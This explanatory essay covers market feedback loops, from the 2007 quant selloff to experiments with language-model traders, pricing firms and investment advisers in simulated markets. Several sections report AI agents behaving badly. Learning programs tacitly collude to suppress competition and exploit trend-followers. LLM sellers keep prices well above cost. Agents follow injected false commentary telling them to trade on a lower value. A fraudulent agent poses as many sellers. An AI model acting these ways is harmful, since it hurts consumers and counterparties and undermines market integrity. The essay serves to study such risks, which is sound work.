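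Khandani and Lo suggest that the selling began with a large fund or bank trading desk that had lost money on mortgages and other credit. To raise cash or cut its risk, it quickly closed a portfolio of shares like those the other funds held. That pushed down the shares the others owned and pushed up the ones they had sold short, so they lost money on both and began to sell too. The selling had stopped by the end of Thursday, either because the funds had finished or because other investors had started to buy.

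Funds often held similar positions because they had learned from the same historical data and used the same few commercial risk models. Rothman made a similar point in an investment bank's report at the time, writing that the funds' risk models had understated the danger because quantitative managers were "creating our own contagion".

Khandani and Lo also ran the simulated strategy on data from August 1998, during the crisis that brought down Long-Term Capital Management, and found no sign of distress. By 2007 much more money was following similar strategies, and the same strategy's average daily return had dropped from 0.57% to 0.13%. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

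In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to find when the selling occurred. They found a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Funds seem to have been selling slowly since July. Intermediaries appear to have withdrawn from 8 August, which would have left the remaining sellers with a thinner market.

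All of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from simulated portfolios rather than the funds' own records, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions speculative. In 2007 they wrote that some of the professionals involved already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those people might not have seen how their own trades fitted into the larger pattern.

### False news in 2000 and 2013

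On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices dropped at once. Press reports put the loss at about $136 billion. The market recovered it within minutes as the news agency and the White House denied the story.

The error came from outside the market, so the initial fall was an exogenous shock. People blamed programs that scan headlines and trade on them, and these programs could have sold before anyone had time to check the message. But the size of the loss doesn't show how many sellers were reacting to the message and how many to the falling price.

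In 2000, when trading was much less automated, a fake press release did similar damage, wiping $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave the same release to three recent language models that were each managing a position in a share, and all three sold everything. The models might do better if told to look for a second source, but none of the 15 published designs for AI trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checked where a report came from and compared it with other sources.

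### Common rules, outside prices and the people who intervened

| | Were the rules alike? | Did they use an outside estimate of value? | What ended the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2011 | No, each seller had its own rule | No, although used copies were on the same page | One seller noticed and reset its price |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Yes, the formulas were similar | No, they used the market price | Central bank support and company buybacks |
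| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Mostly, with similar data and risk models | Often, but risk limits could override it | Selling finished or other investors bought |
| False tweet, 2013 | Probably, since many traders reacted to the same message | Not in the first moments | Denials by the news agency and the White House |

The Amazon case shows that dissimilar rules can create a runaway feedback loop. Two copies of profnath's rule would have lowered the price by a fraction of a per cent each round, and the price exploded only because the second seller used a different rule. Stability depends on how the rules are coupled, meaning how strongly the output of one affects the input of another. Similar rules make the coupling stronger when they all trade in the same direction, as in 1987. In Kohli's simulations of investment agents, market-wide falls also came from automatic selling rules acting at the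 same time, and spreading the agents over more AI providers didn't help.

An outside estimate of value would have stopped the two booksellers, but having one didn't protect the funds in 2007. Many of them used company accounts to judge which shares were cheap, and by their own models the shares became better bargains as the week went on. They sold anyway, because their losses triggered limits that didn't depend on value. An AI agent with an excellent valuation model could do the same if its principal also tells it to cut its holdings after a loss. To know whether an agent will steady a market, we need to know which rule it follows when its rules conflict.

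In the Amazon, 1987 and 2013 cases, the people who corrected the price had information from outside the loop. A bookseller knows that a textbook doesn't cost $23 million, and the White House knew there had been no explosion. Companies buying their own shares in 1987 were less certain of the right price, but they didn't have to infer it from the selling. Their response took more than a day, and the bookseller's probably took weeks. In a market where agents complete purchases all day without anyone looking at the prices, delays that long would allow many bad trades.

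### Episodes that nobody recorded

We know about these episodes because something went visibly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated rules cause trouble. Eisen found the two booksellers only because a colleague wanted that particular book. He thought it very unlikely that he had stumbled on the only such spiral, but nobody counted how many other pairs of pricing programs were stable. People had been using portfolio insurance for some time before October 1987, and Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy made money on average in every year from 1995 to 2007, so both would have looked safe for most of their history.

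Gaps that grow quickly are also more likely to be recorded. If bordeebook had multiplied its rival's price by 1.01 instead of 1.27, the price would have risen by 0.8% a day and taken twelve weeks to double, and nobody would have noticed a $200 textbook. Lasting, unnoticed errors like this may well be more common than crashes.

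## Experiments with AI traders in simulated asset markets

Several groups have recently built simulated asset markets in which the traders are language models. Experimenters can run the same market dozens of times to see how often it crashes, which is impossible with a real episode such as October 1987. They also know the asset's fundamental value throughout.

### A share worth 14

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market design known for producing bubbles among people. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Every period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back all the shares at 14 each. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so at that price shares earn the same average return as cash, and their true value stays at 14 throughout.

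The experiment included three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of one model in each market, and 19 markets of people for comparison. The average price in the human markets typically differed from the share's true value by about 21, which was more than the share was worth. The difference was less than 1 in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and only about 5 in those of GPT-3.5, the worst of the six. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, but on a much smaller scale than people did.

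In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran nearly the same market for 20 periods with fourteen models and found that pricing varied far more between models. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly, while markets of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B typically missed by more than 10. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model from the same family, missed by only about 0.2. So Henning and colleagues' finding holds for the models they tested, but not for language models in general. Updating a model can also change how a whole market behaves.

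The agents' forecasts relied heavily on recent price changes, even though they knew the dividend odds and the interest rate and could have worked out the share's value. When the price had risen 10% in the latest period, their forecasts for ten periods ahead were about 6 percentage points higher. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to. Each agent wrote notes before trading, and during bubbles the agents more often acknowledged in these notes that the share was overpriced and described a plan to sell it to someone else later.

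Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by telling every agent to give less weight to price trends and more to fundamental value, and enlarged them with the opposite instruction. They suggest that regulators could require the first kind of instruction. But that instruction partly tells agents the correct price, which is easy to calculate in this market. They also gave it to every agent, whereas a firm whose agent could earn more by following the trend would have a reason to leave it out.

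### A price made of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment in which participants don't trade at all. Six agents each advise a pension fund by forecasting the price of a share, and their forecasts determine the price. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5%, so its true value is 3/0.05 = 60. The price each period is

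price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The price is what an investor would pay if they expected to collect the dividend of 3, sell at the forecast price and earn 5% overall. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. If they all forecast 100, it is about 98.

Forecasts therefore come nearly true, which makes the positive feedback strong. Suppose the last price the agents saw was 70, 10 above value. If they all forecast 70, the price is 69.5, and the gap closes slowly. If they all expect a gap of 20, the price is 79, and the gap has almost doubled. In general, if the average forecast implies a gap g times the last one, the new gap is g/1.05 times the last one. This ratio is the loop gain, and a bubble can grow when it exceeds 1, which happens when g exceeds 1.05.

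The agents don't know the equation, but they see past prices and their own forecasts and earnings. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that is off by 7 or more earns nothing. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, but an agent learns this only when it tries to go higher. Each run lasts 50 periods. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300, five times the true value, for at least three consecutive periods.

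The table gives results for some of the 15 models and for the people in the 2008 experiment. The last two columns show the published overpricing figures converted into prices.

| All six forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price (true value 60) | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
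| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Five models, the four in the table and o3-mini, formed bubbles. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash priced the share at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but their prices drifted or fluctuated, and at least 79% of their agents made biased forecasts.

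Bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability. Weak models extrapolated in simple ways that didn't push the price far, while the strongest usually worked out the true value. The middling models could fit an accelerating curve to recent prices, and they forecast that prices would keep following it. A test with Qwen3-14B, whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off, directly supports this explanation. With reasoning on, the model formed a bubble in all 20 runs, and with reasoning off, in none of 40. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs.

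Studies define a bubble differently. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst models in Ouyang and Sui's trading market but formed no bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' study. Ouyang and Sui call any price above the true value a bubble, while Saxena and colleagues use a threshold of five times the true value. A typical error of 10 on a share worth 14 leaves the price far below that threshold. Saxena and colleagues also tried a range of other thresholds on their own data, and these hardly changed which runs counted as bubbles.

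### Six different models in one market

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times with the same settings. In single-model markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles. R1-Llama and Gemma had mispriced the share without forming bubbles, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had priced it almost perfectly.

Bubbles formed in 52% of the runs. In 30% of all runs, the bubble's large price swings were confined to the first 25 periods, in 10% they lasted throughout, and in 12% the price was fairly calm for 25 periods before a bubble formed. The price hardly moved in another 30% of the runs, and the remaining 18% had noticeable swings but no bubble.

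With 50 runs, the margin of error on the 52% is about 14 percentage points. The finding about late bubbles is weaker because it rests on six runs. None of the 37 runs at lower temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are) had a late bubble, although 41% to 55% of them had a bubble of some kind. Late bubbles may therefore start only when one agent makes an unusual forecast.

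Two trend-followers out of six should struggle to produce a bubble on their own. If the other four always forecast 60, the two would have to forecast a price more than three times as far from 60 as the last one to keep the gap from shrinking. So some of the other four must have followed the trend too. Saxena and colleagues also point out that the price went well above 655, which is about the highest it could have gone if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60.

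One experiment tested how an accurate model changes its behaviour in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, tested separately, both began by forecasting the true value of 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, blending the true value with the trend before dropping the true value altogether. Gemini-3-Flash soon started predicting what the other forecasters would do and earned an average of 536 points a period, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Compared with a market of six Qwen agents, bubbles rose and burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash and took longer to form with GPT-5 Mini.

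The switch was sensible for each agent because the experiment pays agents for predicting the price, and none of them can make money by selling an overpriced share. When the price is 300, an agent that forecasts 60 is right about the share's value but earns nothing. Fund managers are in a similar position when their clients leave after a few bad months. Traders in Henning and colleagues' market had a better reason to resist overpricing, because anyone who sold above 14 late in the session was almost sure to gain.

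The result also suggests how agents might come to copy one another more under stress, as Nagaraj and Lee conjecture. These agents couldn't see each other's forecasts, but they could all see the price, and following it made their errors more alike.

Some of the models had probably read about the original experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified the 2008 paper, and Gemini-2.5-Flash described its main result. All three models that priced the share correctly were among these five, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar asset. Recognising the experiment wasn't enough to prevent bubbles, since o3 formed one every time.

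### Errors that don't average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far models' trading decisions fall short of the independence that lets mistakes cancel out. They divide each decision into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. Let σ² be the variance of the remainder and ρ the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The average over N agents includes N variances and N(N − 1) correlated pairs, so

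variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term on the right shrinks as the number of agents grows, while the second stays constant and sets a floor.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's answer over five tries. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of 0.010 however many models are averaged, which implies a ρ of nearly a half. By the formula, averaging all seven models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, so adding more would reduce it little further. The typical size of the remainder, the square root of the variance, can fall by only about 30% from its single-model level.

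The correlation was higher between more capable models. Across all 21 pairs, the two models' average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test accounted for 58% of the variation in how closely their remainders matched. Having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The listed models come from providers with two models each, so only about three of the 21 pairs can share a provider, and a test on so few could easily miss a real effect. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than its published significance implies. Not all of the remainder is error, because correlated behaviour would also include cases where a scenario reports analysts' views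 and the better models all take sensible account of them.

### More AI traders, and then false commentary

Ross and colleagues also ran a market for 100 rounds in which the true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. They varied the share of traders that were AI agents from none to all. The other traders bought and sold at random. As the AI share rose, the tracking error fell steadily for all three models they tried. The error was lower for models that traded more for each unit of mispricing. When every trader was an AI agent, it was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the most aggressive model, and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious.

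This experiment is close to the one we need because it varies the share of AI traders and measures tracking error directly. But the AI agents received a noisy estimate of the true value every round, and they replaced uninformed traders rather than human ones, so it is not surprising that prices tracked the true value more closely.

The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to what every agent read each round. When the commentary was ordinary and mixed, the agents still tracked the value well. In the other version, all eight pieces said the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. Tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, and at full participation it was five to seven times as high as with random traders alone. All of the agents' orders pushed the price towards its true value under the mixed commentary, but only 42% to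 68% did under the false commentary, depending on the model.

Belief in the commentary doesn't seem to fully explain the size of the error. Random traders can't follow the jumps in value, so if they leave the price near 100, their tracking error is about 10. The AI agents' error, at five to seven times that, would be 50 to 70. Agents who simply believed the commentary would have stopped selling once the price was 25–30% below value, for an error of about 30. The agents seem to have kept selling well past that level. They could see recent prices, and some may have taken the fall itself as confirmation.

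The false commentary came from outside the market, like the false tweet in 2013, and the damage came mainly from all the traders reading it at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared information can decouple a price from fundamental value, but weaker evidence of endogenous risk. Each setting had only three runs, and a real trader would rarely see eight sources agree on a falsehood with nothing to contradict them. The commentary also contained instructions, so the experiment may have partly measured obedience rather than misjudgement.

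### Whether a mixture of models is safer

Ross and colleagues' algebra implies that using a mixture of models reduces shared error. This is compatible with the result of Saxena and colleagues' experiment, in which a mixture made the outcome unpredictable.

In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the remainder into three parts: σ_a², which comes from quirks shared within a family of models; σ_p², which comes from circumstances that all agents share; and a part unique to each agent. In a large population divided equally among K families, the individual part averages out and the floor becomes

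σ_a²/K + σ_p²

If σ_a² is 4 and σ_p² is 2, the floor is 6 with one model family, 4 with two and 3 with four. Adding more families can't bring it below 2. False commentary that every agent reads adds to σ_p², so mixing models doesn't protect against it. In the simulated market, the main shared circumstance was that the agents all started with similar holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

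This algebra treats the shared circumstances as given, and the seven models answered fixed scenarios that their answers couldn't change. In Saxena and colleagues' market, the most important shared circumstance is the price, which the agents' own forecasts create. When one agent's high forecast raises the price, the others see the rise and some of them change their method. The models' errors differ at first but become more alike because the models all watch the same price. In the mixed market, 41% of the agents' squared forecasting error was common to the whole group.

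Whether mixing models reduces bubbles also depends on what the mixture replaces. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs with the mixture, compared with all of the runs with Qwen3-14B alone and none with Gemini-3-Flash alone. Picking one of the six models at random and using it for every agent would give a one-in-three chance of bubbles, so for this set of models the mixture did worse than a random monoculture. The mixture's results were also harder to predict, but only for someone who already knew how each model behaves alone. Before the models are tested, a monoculture's result is uncertain too, though it will be the same in every run once the model is chosen.

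Results from other mixtures have varied. When Henning and colleagues combined their six models, one market in three had a noticeable bubble. Ouyang and Sui tested pairs of models. In several pairs, the error fell between those of the two models alone, but in others the more accurate model followed the less accurate one, and the error was about as large as with the less accurate model alone. The proportion of each model also seems to matter. In Saxena and colleagues' markets, bubbles always formed when five of the six agents were Qwen, whatever the sixth was.

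Not every agent trades on every piece of news. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) studies markets of 15 agents, five from each of three model families, and argues that the wording of a news item can change which families place orders. If only one family reacts, the market briefly behaves like a monoculture, so a regulator who counted the models in use would overestimate K.

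### Traders that learn by trial and error

The language models in these experiments had finished their training before the market opened, but other researchers have studied simpler programs that learn to trade by trading. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two such studies by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their programs use Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of estimates of what each possible trade will earn in each market situation. After each trade, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards the actual result. With a weight of 0.1 on new experience, an estimate of 20 followed by a profit of 30 becomes 21. The program tries many trades at random at first, and later mostly makes the one with the highest estimate.

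In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave several AI trading programs private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to limit their trading without communicating. For example, if they all know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, competing to buy it quickly takes the price close to 110 and leaves little profit for anyone. If they all buy less, the price stays lower and each earns more.

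The trading programs colluded in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could tell from the price whether a rival had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself, which made cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs abandoned aggressive trades after a few unlucky losses, even though those trades were profitable on average. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the programs competed normally. In both collusive cases, the price reflected less of the programs' information, so a gap between price and value can persist even when the best-informed traders are certain of the value.

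The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds trend-followers, who buy after a price has risen, and arbitrageurs with limited funds. Its trading programs can also anticipate how their trades will affect later market conditions. When the asset's value rises, these programs together push the price above the new value, which attracts the trend-followers, and then sell to them as the price comes back down. The programs don't need to exchange messages or intend to manipulate the market. Models of liquidity spirals assume that informed traders with spare capital will push a price towards the asset's value, but in this study those traders push it away from that value.

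This goes further than the behaviour of Gemini-3-Flash, which profited from predicting trend-followers but could not trade with them. But it depends on a steady supply of trend-followers who never learn from their losses, a rule the researchers built into them. In a real market, traders who kept losing this way would eventually run out of money or change their strategy.

Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. This is true of Q-learning programs, which store what they learn as a table of numbers, but not of language models, several of which recognised the experiment they were in. Q-learning programs also learn strategies that suit the opponents they trained against, and these may work poorly against others.

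### Small markets, built-in feedback and older models

In a market of six forecasters, each has a sixth of the influence on the price, so one odd forecast can start a trend. The same forecast would barely affect the price among thousands of agents. Larger markets might therefore be safer, unless the agents' errors are correlated. Ross and colleagues estimated their floor from seven models and checked the formula by drawing repeatedly from the same seven. They say the floor has yet to be tested in larger populations.

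None of these language-model markets included human traders or let agents choose between several assets. The human benchmarks are also small. Bubbles formed in five of six groups of people and in 26 of 50 mixed AI markets, but six groups are too few to say with much confidence that people are more prone to bubbles.

The rules for setting prices matter at least as much as the choice of model. Saxena and colleagues' equation makes almost any shared forecast come true, and no forecaster can run out of money. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, by contrast, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below its true value, so a large sale from outside lowers the price by 9.2% and it recovers within minutes. Both groups of researchers chose how strongly the price is pulled toward true value, and nobody has measured that pull for agents in a real market.

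For ordinary goods, expectations often have the opposite effect. Producers who expect a high price make more, and the extra supply lowers the price. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), an earlier study that shares three authors with *Machine Spirits*, compared a market of this kind with a positive-feedback one. According to Saxena and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell the two apart. So the bubble results apply best to things people buy to resell, such as shares, and much less to groceries.

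Prices can still be poor where no bubble is possible. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader has a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25 and can trade one unit per round but cannot resell it. Supply and demand balance at $2.00, with six trades.

In a 1962 experiment with people, the typical distance between trading prices and $2.00 fell to 3.5% by the fifth round. It was 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each averaged over ten runs. GPT-5.4 completed only two to four trades a round because its agents kept improving their offers by a cent instead of accepting existing ones. In the last round, its markets achieved 67% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each round allowed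 at most 300 turns, so GPT-5.4's agents might have done better with more time, but in these runs the more capable models priced the good less accurately.

Struski and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and most of the models in the bubble experiments are older. No one seems to have published a repeat of the bubble experiments with the strongest models of late 2026. The pattern across Saxena and colleagues' 15 models suggests that a market made up entirely of these newer models would probably price a share with a known dividend correctly. Their behavior alongside weaker models is harder to predict, because Gemini-3-Flash was among the most accurate models when alone but made bubbles sharper when it had trend-followers to predict.

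## Simulations of shops and investment advisers run by AI agents

An agent that runs a shop or manages someone's savings has more to decide than a trader pricing a single share. Two simulations from 2026 model such agents in detail, and both test safeguards. In one, language models run competing firms in a very simple market. The other uses 33 years of real share returns, but its advisers follow fixed rules that stand in for language models.

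### Five firms and one good

Agent Bazaar, a simulated market from May 2026, has five firms that sell an identical good to 50 consumers for 365 days. A language model runs each firm and sets its price and stock purchases every day. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads and a 5% tax. Consumers together want about 30 units a day on average.

When each consumer compared three of the five firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT 5.4. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Each model had three runs, so these percentages correspond to 13, 10 and 0 bankruptcies out of 15 firms.

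The firms fail because they repeatedly undercut each other. Suppose all five charge $1.40 and sell six units each. Before tax, each makes 6 × $0.40 − $2, or $0.40 a day. If one cuts its price to $1.35 and wins 60% of the customers, it makes $4.30 a day, and the others have to follow. Once all five charge $1.20, each loses $0.80 a day. A firm that then cuts to $1.15 makes $0.70 a day until its rivals respond, so cutting is still more profitable than waiting. Costs and demand stay the same on average, so the failures result only from the firms' reactions to each other.

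Prices then rose well above cost. In most of the Gemini runs, a single surviving firm ended up controlling supply. The final average price was 3.42 times unit cost with Gemini and 3.69 times with GPT 5.4, compared with 1.94 times with Claude. In most real markets, a price that high would attract new sellers, which would limit how long it could last.

The set-up makes some failures likely whoever runs the firms. Five firms that split the market equally must charge about $1.33 a unit to cover their overheads, while one firm serving everybody needs to charge only $1.07. Textbook economics predicts that some firms will leave such a market, but Claude's firms all survived, so the mass bankruptcies weren't inevitable.

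### Why seeing more prices made things worse

Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, modelled how prices depend on the number of offers buyers see when many firms have the same constant cost. If every buyer sees only one price, all firms charge the most that buyers will pay. If every buyer sees at least two, competition brings the price down to cost. When some buyers see one price and others see more, firms charge a range of prices in between.

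The same logic applies to five firms. If all five prices differ, and consumers look at randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest of those, sales divide as follows.

| Firms each consumer sees | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When customers see only one price, a firm gains nothing by undercutting, but when they see three, the cheapest firm gets most of the customers, and two firms sell nothing but still pay their overheads. Firms that sell at cost in Agent Bazaar eventually run out of money because of these overheads, whereas Burdett and Judd's firms have none and can sell at cost indefinitely.

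Prices in Agent Bazaar were most volatile when consumers could see all five firms. Even Claude's prices swung widely in that setting, so its good results with three visible firms didn't hold under stronger competition. This casts some doubt on the hope that shopping agents will improve markets by comparing many more offers than people can. Better comparison lowers prices at first, but if it also bankrupts most sellers, buyers may pay more later.

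Other experiments with AI sellers have produced prices that stay too high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 in a market where a small price cut doesn't win every customer. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive price. Three agents settled 36% above it, but five settled only 3% above it.

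Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. They found that prices depended on how sellers set up their models. Models that saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices well above cost. When models that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 periods faced each other, their prices drifted down towards cost.

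Agent Bazaar has five sellers of an identical good, and in its sample prompt a firm sees the average market price but not each rival's price. Based on these two studies, all three features should encourage hard competition. They don't explain why Claude's firms held their prices at nearly twice cost when Gemini's didn't, since both faced the same market.

### Firms that hold a price floor

Agent Bazaar first tried changing the instructions. It told some or all of the five firms never to sell below cost including overheads, not to match rivals' price cuts, and to buy only the stock they expected to sell. With Gemini 3 Flash, this prevented most bankruptcies only when all five firms had these instructions, and fewer than 20% then failed. When three firms had them, prices were less extreme, but over 80% of firms still went bankrupt.

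Three steady firms aren't enough, probably because the other two can undercut them and take most of their sales. A consumer who sees three of the five firms at random will miss both cheaper ones only one time in ten, which leaves the three steady firms with about three sales a day between them. With one sale each, a firm would have to charge $3 to break even, and any consumer who saw a cheaper firm would buy from it instead.

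The designers then trained a small model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, by rewarding it for good results in the simulated market. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. The survival rate of firms without the trained model also rose, from zero to 68%. The designers attribute this to firms with a credible price floor, which stop the series of price cuts before the cuts ruin every firm.

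The training markets lasted only 32 days, so survival is a weak test. A firm that started with the usual $500 and did nothing would pay only $64 in overheads. The untrained firms that went bankrupt must therefore have sold far below cost or bought stock that they couldn't sell, and some of the improvement may come from more careful ordering. The trained model also faced rivals that never learned, and it might do worse against firms that learned to exploit a competitor that won't cut its price.

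Consumers pay for this stability, because the $2 price is 50% higher than the $1.33 that five firms need to cover their costs. If five real shops all used a model trained to keep prices at twice cost, a competition authority would have good reason to investigate.

The designers also rated 20 models on a combined score for stability, honesty, consumer welfare and profit. The trained model came first with 0.79, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.60 and GPT 5.4 with 0.38, but unlike the general-purpose models, it had been trained in these markets. Larger models did not reliably score higher. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.57, while one with 405 billion scored 0.18.

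A second Agent Bazaar market tests resistance to fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, but one dishonest agent poses as up to nine of the sellers. Training raised the rate at which a cautious buying agent detected the false sellers from 88% to 92%. But its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33%, which means much of its protection came from not trading. If every buyer were that cautious, honest sellers would struggle to find customers.

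### Buyers who take the first offer

Undercutting works only if buyers compare prices, and many AI buyers hardly do. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulation of customers' agents dealing with restaurants and contractors, every model tested chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Because all the models were biased towards the first proposal, using a mixture of them wouldn't remove the bias.

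In Burdett and Judd's terms, a buyer who accepts the first adequate offer sees only one price. Firms selling to such buyers would have little reason to undercut each other. They would compete to reply fastest, and prices could rise towards the most that buyers will pay. So the same shop agents might crash a market where buyers compare offers, but overcharge buyers who accept the first adequate one. *Magentic Marketplace* can't show which would happen, because its sellers don't adjust to past results.

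Longer lists of search results didn't help these buyers either. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, consumers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

### How the simulated advisers work

Kohli's simulation is about automated investment advice. The market consists of 20 large US shares. Their underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real data from 1990 to 2022, which the simulation reshuffles in blocks averaging 20 days, so that turbulent days stay together. AI agents manage between 1% and 15% of the market, usually 5%, and each agent acts for one client. It goes through four steps:

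1. **Forming a view.** The agent estimates how well each share will do. Its estimate combines an opinion common to all AI models, the quirks of its own provider's model, the client's circumstances and recent returns.
2. **Choosing a portfolio.** It tilts the client's usual mix slightly towards the shares it likes. It updates this target only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day when prices didn't move, 25% after a typical move and 70% after a move four times that size.
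3. **Checking risk.** The check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility limit. If volatility is twice the limit, they halve the client's shareholdings. Three in ten follow a loss rule, which halves the holdings after a 15% fall from their client's peak wealth.
4. **Trading.** The agent places its trades at once, and the combined trades of all the agents move prices.

The new prices feed back into the next risk check. A fall in prices raises measured volatility and deepens clients' losses, so more agents sell, even when no debt is involved.

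### Views worth about two independent investors

However many clients the agents serve, their views are much less varied than the number suggests. If N clients' agents hold views with an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, the effective number of independent investors is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For large N this comes to 1/ρ. It is the number of fully independent investors whose average view would vary just as much, so it expresses the variance floor from the trading experiments as a head count. Kohli calculates the correlation as

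ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the part of a view that reflects the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. The correlation between different providers' models, c, is 0.48, based on Ross and colleagues' measurements. H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which puts H at 0.66.

With these values, ρ is 0.49 and the effective number is 2.0. Even if every client used a different provider, the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because the outputs of different providers' models are so similar.

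The figure of two is less certain than the formula. General chatbot use may be a poor guide to who supplies investment advice, and using market shares based on business spending raises the effective number to 2.7. The assumed value of h matters more. The effective number would be 1.5 if only a fifth of each view came from the client's circumstances, and about 6 if four-fifths did.

### Losses in the worst weeks

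Kohli measures danger as the five-day market fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. At consumer levels of provider concentration, this loss is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The estimates are noisy. Another set of runs at 5%, apparently with the same settings, gives 1.95%.

Kohli compared the continuous loop with an older kind of automated adviser that has identical views, to see how much the loop adds. The older adviser reviews each client every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days, and checks risk only then. Tail losses under continuous advice were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as under the older adviser, depending on the agents' share of the market. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79, so the true difference there might be small. The comparison also simultaneously changes how often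 the risk check runs, how fast trades happen, and whether clients' attention after a big move triggers trading.

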